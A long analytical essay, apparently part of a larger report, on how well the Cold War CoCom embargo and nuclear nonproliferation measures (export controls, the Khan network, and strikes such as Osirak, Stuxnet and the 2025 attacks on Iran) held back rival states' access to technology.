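CoCom never had a treaty. Its members kept it an informal "gentlemen's agreement" because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025). Membership eventually reached 17 and included the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. Delegates met in Paris, where a secretariat of about a dozen people had a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. Until 1976 it had no computer system and no military advisers, according to *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989).

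The members negotiated three lists of goods to withhold, covering atomic energy, munitions and dual-use items. They argued mostly about the dual-use list. An item could go on it if it was specially designed for making arms, if it contained know-how that would significantly help an arms industry, or if the Soviet bloc lacked it and was unlikely to catch up. Every member had to agree. The lists were secret, but outsiders could infer most of their contents from the export rules each country published.

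A company that wanted to sell a listed item applied to its own government. That government could decide alone on the less sensitive half of the dual-use list, but for the rest it had to ask CoCom for an exception, which any other member could block.

Each member government also enforced the embargo itself. The importer's government certified that the goods would arrive and would not leave again without its permission, and the buyer declared what they were for. Customs officers and police in each country were supposed to catch anyone who lied. Some countries barely had enough staff for this work. In 1987 the US Commerce Department's licensing office employed 488 officials, while Norway's employed six. CoCom could not punish a member that ignored the rules.

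In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American manufacturer, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then changed its mind because a French company was already supplying similar presses, and asked CoCom for an exception. CoCom turned the request down because France had never admitted to the sales. The Soviet Union still had the French presses, and only Cyril Bath, which had asked permission, lost business.

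### Longer lists and reluctant allies

By the 1960s the members had settled on a fairly narrow list, and Lind and Mastanduno judge that the system worked reasonably well. In 1976 a Pentagon advisory panel argued in the Bucy Report that the US government should worry less about finished products than about the know-how to design and manufacture them. A Soviet ministry that learned how to make computers would no longer be limited to the ones it could buy. The Pentagon followed up with a Militarily Critical Technologies List, which covered fifteen broad fields and ran to 800 pages.

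The panel's reasoning was sound, but it removed the natural limit on the embargo list. Officials can ask whether a machine is going to a hospital or a missile factory, but knowledge of how to make circuits is useful to both. The Bucy Report even called for controls on ordinary commercial computers, arguing that using them would improve the Soviet population's "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington pressed its allies to tighten restrictions on personal computers, although anyone in the West could buy one in a shop.

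Domestic politics also favored tighter controls. Western companies had sold the Soviet Union more than $1.5 billion of equipment for a truck plant on the Kama River, which officials had considered a civilian project. When trucks from the plant turned up with Soviet troops in Afghanistan, members of Congress were furious. Like the regulators that AI Impacts studied, export officials learned that it was safer to refuse a sale. Presidents Carter and Reagan also tightened controls to punish Soviet conduct unrelated to the military value of the goods, such as the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky.

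By the late 1980s the American control list had 214 categories, of which only 124 matched CoCom's. In the other 90, American companies needed licences for goods that European and Japanese competitors could sell more freely. The American government wanted its allies to adopt the longer list, partly for security and partly so that American exporters would stop losing business. The allies had more to lose, because trade with the East made up 1.7% of American exports but 2% to 6% of the larger European countries' trade.

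The United States helped weaken the embargo by seeking exceptions itself. Members requested thousands of exceptions a year during the détente of the 1970s, when relations with Moscow improved. The Nixon administration let the American company Bryant Grinder sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. Other governments saw this and asked for more exceptions.

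The worst quarrel was over a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, the United States imposed sanctions and extended them to European companies working on the pipeline, claiming it had the power to do so because their products used American technology. Margaret Thatcher, probably Reagan's closest ally, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts, and the sanctions had almost no effect on the Soviet Union.

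Coordination should have been fairly easy because the suppliers were military allies who feared the same enemy, the Soviet bloc never accounted for more than 10% of their trade, and a decision in Paris applied to all of them at once. But each supplier had a reason to cheat whenever it suspected another of cheating. If the Soviet Union was going to get a machine from somebody anyway, a company that refused to sell lost the revenue without protecting anyone. The makers of execution drugs did not face this problem because they earned so little from sales to prisons.

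### The Toshiba–Kongsberg case

The best-known breach began when John Walker, a US Navy submariner, and his family sold the Soviet Union secrets that revealed how easily the Americans could follow its submarines by their propeller noise. Quieter propellers have complex curved blades, and cutting these accurately takes a very large milling machine that a computer can move along many axes at once. CoCom prohibited the sale of machine tools with three or more axes.

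In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation, Tekmashimport, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary just over half owned by the electronics group Toshiba Corporation. Toshiba Machine had turned down Soviet requests before, but Lind and Mastanduno write that it reconsidered after learning that French companies were breaking the rules by selling similar equipment.

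The parties signed five contracts in 1981. One covered four nine-axis milling machines, with spare parts and five years of servicing. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) puts the price at $17.4 million and describes each machine as two storeys high and weighing more than 220 tonnes. Under two more contracts, the trading arm of Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computers to control the machines. The last two contracts provided Wako Koeki's commission.

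Both manufacturers lied to get their export licences. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was shipping a simpler two-axis model to an electric power utility in Leningrad. Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its computers were for less sophisticated machinery. Engineers from the two companies then made six trips to the Soviet Union to install the equipment in a Leningrad shipyard, where two of the machines were in place by December 1983. Toshiba Machine also sold four five-axis machines for $10.7 million, falsely described in the paperwork as drilling machines. These were running by late 1984.

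None of the inspectors noticed. By the Japanese account, the sale came to light in December 1985 because the manager of Wako Koeki's Moscow office demanded money to keep quiet, did not get it, and wrote to CoCom. Pentagon officials said they had deduced it from a series of clues, which by some accounts included Soviet submarines becoming quieter. The two accounts are compatible, and the licensing system did not detect the sale in either. The public learned of the affair from a Detroit newspaper in April 1987.

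A Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion on anti-submarine warfare to compensate. Senator Jesse Helms said that NATO had been able to hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away but could now hear them from only ten miles away.

These claims are probably too strong. Soviet submarines had begun to get much quieter in the late 1970s, before Toshiba Machine delivered anything, and much of a submarine's noise comes from pumps and other machinery, which a better propeller does not quiet. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, the company said that the Soviet Union already had French machines for the same purpose. Toshiba had an interest in saying so, but the French sales did take place. Merton, in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition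 Today*, writes that the $30 billion figure depended mainly on an exaggerated claim that the whole American nuclear submarine fleet would need replacing. Published estimates run from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody knew much about the true figure. The machines very likely helped the Soviet navy make quiet propellers sooner and in larger numbers, though how much sooner is unclear.

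Japan and Norway acted first. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million, and the chairman and the president of Toshiba Corporation resigned. A Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives in March 1988, but only for supplying parts and software after the original sale. Japan's three-year time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines themselves had passed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager.

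Washington could not simply prosecute, since the machines contained no American technology and the sellers were foreign, but it could close the American market to them. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn, and the Senate voted to ban all imports from both sellers' corporate groups for two to five years. Toshiba was then selling billions of dollars of goods a year in the United States. The Reagan administration opposed the ban, fearing that allies would retaliate or lose interest in CoCom. American manufacturers also lobbied against it, because many relied on Toshiba parts.

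The final penalties were much milder. *Executive Order 12661* (National Archives, 1988) barred US government agencies from buying from any of the four companies, including the parents, for three years. It also banned imports for three years, but only from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company, so Toshiba's televisions and laptops stayed on sale. The United States faced the asymmetry problem that Fishman describes. It could have hurt Toshiba badly, but only by also hurting its own computer industry.

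The affair did improve enforcement. Japan lengthened prison terms for violators and planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway proposed to extend its time limit for prosecutions from two years to ten. The one-year export ban alone cost Toshiba Machine several times what it had earned from the two sales, which came to $28 million before expenses. But in 1981 nobody at the company could have expected a penalty of that size, because governments had overlooked most earlier violations.

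### Spies, front companies and copies

Toshiba Machine had shipped its goods straight to Leningrad, but most evasion of the embargo was less direct. The CIA described it in an unclassified 1982 report, *Soviet Acquisition of Western Technology*, which appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982). The agency counted several thousand Soviet-bloc officers collecting technology around the world under cover as diplomats, journalists and trade officials.

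Many of the buyers worked through companies. By the end of the 1970s, the Soviet Union and its allies owned more than 300 firms in Western Europe and more than 20 in the United States. An American-registered firm could legally buy and study controlled equipment. It broke the law only if it sent the equipment or its technical data abroad without a licence. Other buyers set up dummy companies, which ordered chipmaking machines and shipped them through several countries to hide where they were going. Sweden, Austria and Switzerland were useful stops because they were outside CoCom.

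The Soviet Union diverted some Western equipment to military use without smuggling it. It bought two huge floating drydocks from the West for civilian use and gave them to its navy, in 1978 and 1981. They were the only docks in its Northern and Pacific fleets that could service its new aircraft carriers.

Spies obtained documents as well as hardware. William Bell, a radar engineer at an American defence company, was short of money when a neighbour befriended him. The neighbour was a Polish intelligence officer posing as vice president of a machinery importer in Illinois. Over three years Bell sold him more than 20 secret reports for $110,000. Their subjects included the radar of the F-15 fighter and the Patriot missile.

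Soviet-bloc engineers also copied the design of IBM's 360 and 370 machines for the Ryad series, their main family of large computers. This saved them the risk of developing an architecture that might not work, but it tied them to designs IBM had already brought to market.

The CIA reported that the Soviet bloc had acquired hundreds of pieces of chipmaking equipment, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, over about ten years. It estimated that this equipment together could meet all of the Soviet military's need for high-quality chips, or half of the country's total need for chips. The estimate describes what the equipment could do if the Soviet Union combined it and ran it well, not how many working chips it produced. The CIA was also writing while the Reagan administration was seeking stricter controls, and an alarming report helped to make the case for them.

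The agency was more measured about the ball-bearing machines. It thought Soviet factories could probably have made good enough bearings on their own machines by throwing away an abnormally large share of the output. If Washington had blocked the sale, Soviet missiles would still have become more accurate, but more slowly and at greater expense.

In the same year John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, said that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. People usually quote this as proof that technology got past the embargo. It is also some evidence that the embargo had an effect, because the Soviet Union would have had little need to steal technology it could buy openly.

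### Did the embargo delay the Soviet military?

CoCom's purpose was to preserve the West's "qualitative technology edge" in weapons, as a statement in the Reagan Library (1987) put it. By that standard a delay would be a success, and some officials believed they had achieved one. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's work on export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years, but he did not say how much of the lead they accounted for. Philip Hanson, who wrote a standard 1981 study of Soviet technology imports, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on the Soviet military because it helped to delay progress.

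In a recent essay, *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Galeev and Sastry are more confident, writing that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". But most of the essay is about leaks, poor enforcement and Soviet mismanagement, and they do not try to separate the embargo's effect from that of the mismanagement.

Officials at the time did not even agree on how large the lead was:

| Estimate | American lead |
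|---|---|
| Mountain, electronics, 1978 | 2–5 years |
| Defense Department, microelectronics, mid-1970s | 10–12 years |
| Defense Department, microelectronics, mid-1980s | 4–6 years |
| CIA, semiconductor industry, 1986 | 8–9 years |

The estimates did not all measure the same thing, since a country can put a good chip into a missile years before its factories can make such chips in bulk. But they differ by more than the delay Mountain was trying to explain, so they can't show whether the controls added two years or none.

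Lind and Mastanduno think that the Soviet Union's main problem was its inability to absorb technology, meaning to put it to work, spread it to other factories and improve on it. Soviet managers had to meet production quotas, and stopping a line to install something unfamiliar put the quota at risk. They also had no competitors forcing them to change. In Hanson's research on the chemical industry, Soviet plant managers made British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three anticlockwise turns. Copying also kept the Soviets behind in electronics, because by the time their engineers had reproduced a Western chip plant, Western companies had moved on to a better one.

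A good deal of evidence suggests that the Soviet Union's own management held back its technology more than the embargo did. Merton cites a 1975 survey which found that many of the 4,000 photocopiers Xerox had sold the Soviet Union years earlier were idle, while 85% of design offices still copied drawings by hand. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. In a 1986 assessment, the CIA blamed the semiconductor gap mainly on Soviet production and management, and listed export controls as only "possibly" a factor.

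The argument is weaker for the armed forces, which were CoCom's target. The Soviet military had first claim on money, equipment and the best engineers, and Lind and Mastanduno accept that it was reasonably good at innovation. The few milling machines in one Leningrad shipyard were useful even if such machines never spread through the economy.

The two explanations also overlap, because some of what looks like Soviet incompetence may have been an effect of the embargo. A legal buyer gets training, spare parts and visits from the manufacturer's engineers, while a smuggler usually gets only the equipment. Toshiba Machine's customers were an exception, getting five years of servicing with an illegal purchase. But the photocopiers and the British chemical equipment arrived legally, with all the help the sellers could offer, and Soviet managers still used them badly.

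Better evidence could separate the effect of the embargo from that of the Soviet economic system. If Soviet industries fell just as far behind in fields that CoCom left alone as in fields that it controlled, the economic system would be the more likely cause. The comparison would have to account for the pace of Western progress, which was unusually fast in chips. If the embargo mattered, the gap should also have narrowed when Soviet access improved. According to the Defense Department's figures, the gap in microelectronics halved over a decade of generous exceptions and heavy espionage. But the department based those figures on documents from a single KGB source, and it wanted tighter controls.

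Soviet records would be more convincing than either. They could show which weapons programmes waited for an embargoed machine, for how long, and how much more than the Western price their buyers paid. A high premium and long waits would mean the embargo held the programmes back. If the machines arrived promptly and then sat in their crates, Lind and Mastanduno would be right. Merton suggests that the best indirect evidence that the controls hurt the Soviet Union is how hard it lobbied against them, but Moscow would have wanted cheaper and easier purchases even if it could get everything by other means.

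Hanson's "probably" seems about right for now. The embargo made advanced machines slower and more expensive to obtain, which most likely delayed some weapons by a few years. It is a much weaker explanation for the general backwardness of Soviet industry, which extended to goods that anyone was free to sell. Lind and Mastanduno see this as a warning for current controls on China's chip industry, because Chinese companies are far better at absorbing foreign technology than Soviet ones were.

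## Keeping enriched uranium and plutonium out of reach

CoCom's members argued over hundreds of categories of goods because an army can use almost any advanced machine. Governments that want to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can focus on fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Every nuclear weapon needs it, so a country without it cannot build one, even if it has trained physicists and missiles. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) calls producing this material the most difficult step in making a nuclear weapon.

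Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that weapons use. Enrichment plants raise that share, but slowly, because uranium's isotopes are chemically identical and differ only slightly in weight. The alternative is plutonium, which forms inside nuclear reactors and can be extracted from the used fuel at a reprocessing plant. Both routes require specialised industrial facilities, but civilian nuclear power uses the same kinds of facility, so governments have never been able to agree on an outright ban.

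### Inspectors and suppliers

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They also accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which accounts for the nuclear material in the facilities they declare. As Wood and colleagues explain, the inspectors' job is to detect cheating early enough for other governments to intervene. Inspectors can't physically prevent anyone from making a bomb.

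The treaty also gives its members an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits them to sharing the technology as fully as possible. Developing countries have long complained that export controls break this promise. *Non-proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) describes three UN resolutions on the subject that have passed since 2021 with growing support. China proposed them, although it belongs to the group of suppliers that sets the controls.

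The Nuclear Suppliers Group began as a response to India's explosion of a nuclear device in May 1974. India had used Canadian and American technology, including a research reactor that Canada supplied without requiring inspections. In July, Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, discussed with his staff the idea of bringing the main exporters together. Seven governments, including the Soviet Union's, then formed what became the group.

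The members agreed on a list of nuclear items they would export only under inspection, and promised restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. But Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, a history based on newly opened British archives, argues that the group was incomplete for its first 15 years or so. Canada, Britain and the United States wanted buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspectors, including ones they had built themselves. France refused, and French officials said they did not want a CoCom for nuclear technology. The group also left out dual-use goods, such as machine tools and electronics, which also have ordinary industrial uses. It published its guidelines in 1978 and did not meet again until 1991.

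Pakistan benefited from the lack of rules on dual-use goods. British officials knew by 1976 that it was buying such goods, but they had no forum for raising this with other suppliers, and they spent several years arranging controls item by item. The suppliers' group met again only after inspectors discovered how far Iraq had got with a secret weapons programme. It then added dual-use goods to its lists, made inspection of all facilities a condition of supply and set up a system for sharing information. As with the American laws on drug precursors, governments tightened the rules against each method after somebody had used it.

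### From 44 acres to a school cafeteria

The rules assumed that enrichment would remain a huge undertaking. During the Second World War, the United States enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, partly by gaseous diffusion, pumping uranium gas repeatedly through porous barriers. The diffusion plant covered 44 acres under one roof and employed about 12,000 people at its wartime peak. By 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, according to *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014).

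A gas centrifuge does the same job by spinning the gas very fast, so the heavier isotope collects towards the wall. Kemp estimates that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could have built a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would have fitted in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. In 2014 such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million.

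Gaseous diffusion was a good chokepoint because few countries could afford a plant, none could build one quickly, and nobody could hide one. The centrifuge made enrichment plants cheaper, quicker to build and, most of all, easier to hide. Wood and colleagues write that a centrifuge plant uses about as much power for its floor area as a catering business, while a diffusion plant uses more than 60 times as much. A centrifuge plant also leaks so little gas that inspectors are unlikely to find a secret one unless they already know where to look.

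Even a declared centrifuge plant just large enough to fuel one commercial reactor could instead produce material for dozens of weapons a year, and its operators could make the switch before other governments had agreed on a response. Buying fuel abroad is usually cheaper than enriching uranium at home, but the difference is too small to show that a government's civilian reason for enriching is a pretext. If enrichment at home cost three times the market price, the electricity would cost less than 10% more, and a government could reasonably call that insurance against a cutoff of foreign fuel.

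The United States helped centrifuge technology spread before it tried to contain it. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, had solved one of the centrifuge's main mechanical problems while working in the Soviet Union. American intelligence agents intercepted him after his release in 1956, and he was eventually persuaded to repeat his work at the University of Virginia. The results led to new machines in the United States and at Urenco, a company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. Declassified papers published by the National Security Archive show that the United States began to regard centrifuges as a serious proliferation risk only in 1960. It then adopted a policy of denying them to other countries, and Brazil was an early target.

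### Kemp's twenty programmes

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had advised the State Department, tested whether that policy could have worked. He traced centrifuge development in about twenty countries, examined what a basic centrifuge requires, and used declassified British and American government studies of the same question. He and his colleagues also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen national programmes, including Pakistan's and Iran's.

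Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, reports Kemp's finding that 13 out of 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help, and adds that several of the others could have done so. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries, out of 21 programmes, acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Kemp concludes that technology stopped being a real barrier during the 1970s and 1980s. The basic centrifuge had hardly changed since the 1960s, while ordinary workshops almost everywhere had improved.

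In MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview about the study, Kemp said governments should stop believing they can "control the destiny of nations by regulating access to technology". He would put more effort into the reasons states want the bomb, chiefly fear of their enemies and the pursuit of status. He would still keep the controls. They slow a country down by forcing it to develop its own machines and solve its own engineering problems. They also make high-performance centrifuges harder to build and impede other routes to a weapon.

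The study is stronger evidence that many states can build a centrifuge than that nearly all can. Kemp looked at governments that had started a programme, so his sample would miss any whose engineers had advised against one, much as data on economic pressure miss abandoned threats. Some of the successes, such as Italy and Sweden, were also rich industrial countries. A state with a few working centrifuges in a laboratory still has much to do before it can run hundreds or thousands of them in a plant for months.

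Kemp acknowledges that running a research programme remains hard. Libya failed at it, and Iraq possibly did too, because of politics and bureaucracy rather than a lack of parts. Lind and Mastanduno gave much the same explanation for the Soviet Union's trouble with Western machines. Export controls make such weaknesses worse, so they may be most effective against governments that are already struggling.

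### The Khan network

India's 1974 test spurred Pakistan's weapons programme. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for Urenco in the Netherlands, copied centrifuge blueprints and took them home. He used the designs and his European contacts to build the plant that produced material for Pakistan's first bomb. From the late 1980s he sold old Pakistani parts and drawings to Iran and Libya. Iraq suspected a trap and declined his offer, but got help from disaffected German engineers instead.

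*Reforming Nuclear Export Controls*, by Anthony, Ahlström and Fedchenko, counts such cases as failures of export control, and that seems right. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said in 2004 that buyers could turn to "a sophisticated worldwide network" for systems that had once been almost impossible to get. Khan had shown that suppliers can agree on every rule and still lose control of the technology through one employee with access to the drawings.

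His sales also count against the strongest version of Kemp's argument. If basic centrifuges were easy to build, Iran and Libya had little reason to buy them from a smuggler. Even with his help, both made slow progress. Iran received its first blueprints and components in 1987. By its own account it first tested a centrifuge with uranium gas in 1999, and it did not run a complete group of 164 machines until April 2006. Diplomatic pressure led it to suspend enrichment for about two of those 19 years, and it may not have been in a hurry before that. Still, the 12 years between the first drawings and the first test with uranium suggest that the work was difficult, or at least that buying parts in secret is a poor way to learn it.

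Libya did worse, and had assembled very little when German and Italian authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to it in October 2003. Muammar Gaddafi renounced the programme two months later, and most of the equipment went to the United States. The interception was probably not decisive, because Gaddafi badly wanted relief from sanctions and had been negotiating with British and American officials since before the seizure. But Libya was easier to catch than a country that makes its own parts, because it depended on shipments from Khan that could be intercepted.

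The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a better record than its early critics expected. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, counts nine member states that are known or suspected to have carried out secret nuclear work. He says all but Iraq and Syria gave it up voluntarily or under persuasion, well short of a weapon. His count overstates the treaty's success because he lists North Korea among the states outside it. North Korea was a member until 2003, when it became the first country to withdraw. It built up the expertise it needed while it was a member and, by its own account, made weapons with plutonium from a reactor supposedly acquired for research.

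### Bombing and sabotage

Some governments have tried to destroy a rival's facilities instead of relying on rules, though rarely. The results are hard to judge, even when photographs show wrecked buildings.

The first case was a nearly perfect chokepoint. German physicists in the Second World War wanted heavy water, a rare form of water, for an experimental reactor that might eventually have led to a bomb. Nearly all of it came from a factory at Vemork in occupied Norway, which produced it as a by-product of making hydrogen for fertiliser. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up the production equipment and destroyed about 500 kilograms of heavy water. The Germans repaired the damage within months. American bombers hit the site in November, and the Germans decided to move what was left to Germany. In February 1944 Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing civilians as well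 as soldiers.

The attacks ended heavy-water production at Vemork, but they probably did not delay a German bomb by much. German officials had already concluded in 1942 that a weapon would not be ready in time to affect the war, and had kept the research small. The Allies could not have known this, so the raids were a sensible precaution.

#### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed a French-built reactor at Osirak, near Baghdad, in less than two minutes. The reactor had not yet started operating. Israel had been trying to stop the project for years. Its agents had damaged the reactor's cores with explosives at a French factory in 1979, and may also have murdered three engineers working for the Iraqi programme.

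Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, claimed in 2002 that the raid on the Osiraq reactor had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Reiter thinks it delayed Iraq very little, because the reactor was a poor way to make a bomb (*Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*). Estimates of the reactor's potential plutonium output ranged from one kilogram a year (the CIA) to eight (Israel). The Congressional Research Service thought that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to get enough plutonium for one weapon, even if it evaded every inspection.

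Iraq would have had difficulty avoiding detection. French technicians worked at the reactor continuously and filed daily reports. Iraq would have had to move heavy, highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool more than a thousand times without their noticing. It would also have used far more fuel than normal research required, and France, which supplied the fuel, could have stopped deliveries. Some former inspectors were less confident, pointing out that Iraq had shut inspectors out for several months in 1980 on the pretext that an Iranian air raid had made the building unsafe. But French technicians stayed on the site during that time, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

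The Osirak raid's effect on Saddam Hussein probably mattered more than the loss of the reactor. Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, finds that the raid set off a new, secret weapons programme. It also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, but by 1991 it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear capability. Dan Reiter cites Saddam's December 1979 order to his scientists to build a weapon, so the raid may have accelerated an ambition rather than created one. In both accounts, Iraq was more determined after the attack, and its work was much harder for outsiders to see.

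*The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, makes a fair argument in the raid's defence: events after the attack delayed Iraq's programme for far longer than the physical damage alone would have. Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and the war and inspections that followed ended the programme. But crediting the raid with that outcome means assuming that Iraq would otherwise have had a weapon by 1990. That seems unlikely, because its reactor was closely watched and badly suited to the purpose. Israel also could not have planned on Saddam choosing to invade Kuwait when he did.

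In September 2007, Israel bombed another reactor, this time in the Syrian desert. Syria had never declared the reactor to inspectors. After the strike, Syria cleared the ruins and did not rebuild, and within four years it was in a civil war. There is no sign that it redoubled its nuclear effort, as Iraq did after its reactor was bombed.

#### Stuxnet

In 2009 and 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, made about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin until they broke. Officials in the Obama administration estimated that it set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Outside analysts were more doubtful, because Iran replaced the broken machines within months and its output of enriched uranium kept rising through 2010. The worm did cause some delay, and its advantages over bombing were that it killed no one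 and gave Iran no obvious reason to expel inspectors. It probably worked only once, since Iranian engineers then knew what to look for.

#### Iran since June 2025

The largest attack on a nuclear programme so far began on 13 June 2025, when Israel started a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran. The United States joined on 22 June. It dropped 12 of its heaviest conventional bombs on Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain that Israel's weapons could not reach, according to CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that outsiders knew were operating.

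The sites were under IAEA inspection at the time. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said during the campaign that he had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon (Arms Control Association, *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*). But Iran had accumulated about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. PBS reported Grossi's warning that this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to make them.

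American estimates of the delay varied. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July 2025 that it was one to two years. Neither estimate was very informative unless one knew what had happened to the uranium Iran had already enriched. In terms of the shortage model, the bombs cut new supply almost to nothing but may have left the stock untouched. Iran could finish enriching that stock in a far smaller plant than the ones it lost.

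Iran responded by suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In November 2025 the agency still believed the uranium had stayed at the bombed sites, but it was relying on satellite images. A second and longer war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear facilities. Iran and the United States signed a 14-point memorandum in June to end the war. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) quoted Grossi as expecting inspections to go ahead.

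Inspections had not resumed at the bombed sites by late November 2026. In the previous quarter, the IAEA's only inspections in Iran had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (2026). The United States and its European allies accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran for the disruption meant blaming the victim of the attack, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

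Iran also has a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which it declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but that was the day the bombing started. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report in which the IAEA admits it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

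Officials and nuclear experts interviewed for Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* judged that the strikes had slowed the programme significantly without eliminating it. That seems right, but the strikes also made inspectors lose track of Iran's enriched uranium, whose amount and location they knew before June 2025. Eighteen months later, nobody outside Iran can say how much there is or where it is.

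Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer had predicted something like this in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011). She suggested that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, as Syria apparently did. A state that is partway there might rebuild or give up. In her view, a state that has mastered the whole process, such as Iran, can rebuild fastest and has the most reason to want a deterrent. She also warned that bombing drives programmes underground and gives outsiders a false sense of security. Her theory rests on very few cases, and nobody can yet check whether Iran has decided to build a weapon.

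### Why so few states have the bomb

President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Many others, including Japan and Germany, have the industry and expertise to build nuclear weapons.

Most of these countries have not tried to build a weapon. Kemp points out that Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges and then stopped, as did most of the countries he studied. They seem content to know that they could build a weapon if they needed one. Many have the protection of the United States or close ties to it, and building a bomb would put their trade and security at risk for little gain. Jenkins adds that members of the treaty value it because it spares them an arms race with their neighbours. A government considering breaking out must also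 take into account that another country may attack it before it finishes.

Italy and Sweden held back for other reasons, so export controls can't explain this restraint. The controls matter more for governments that wanted a weapon. About ten have tried to get one since the treaty took effect, not counting Argentina and Brazil, which seem to have wanted only the option of building one. India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea succeeded, though South Africa later dismantled its bombs. Taiwan, South Korea, Libya, Iraq, Syria and, as far as anyone knows, Iran did not get a weapon.

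Only four of the ten attempts succeeded, which is a low rate for a technology that dates from 1945, but a shortage of parts was not clearly the main cause of any of the six failures. American pressure stopped Taiwan and South Korea. War and inspections stopped Iraq, and an air raid stopped Syria. Libya gave up its programme in a deal, after making little use of the equipment it had bought. Iran has faced sanctions, sabotage, negotiation and two bombing campaigns.

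Controls contributed to most of these outcomes by making the programmes slower and easier to notice, which gave other governments time to act. In the mid-1970s, South Korea planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France. It cancelled the purchase in 1976 after the United States threatened to withhold finance for a civilian power reactor and to reconsider its military alliance with Seoul. Washington might have learned of the plan too late to make these threats if South Korea had been able to build the plant quickly and secretly by itself, and South Korea might have ignored them if it had not depended on American troops. Pakistan had no such protector to lose, and it carried on with Khan's centrifuges after France backed out of selling it a reprocessing plant in 1978.

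## How the producers of ozone-destroying chemicals were made to stop

Pakistan, Iraq and the drug traffickers kept looking for other routes after losing the ones they had used. A chokepoint is much easier to keep closed when the companies that control it are content to leave the business. The makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) fought regulation for more than a decade, accepted limits in 1987, and within a few years were helping to end the trade altogether.

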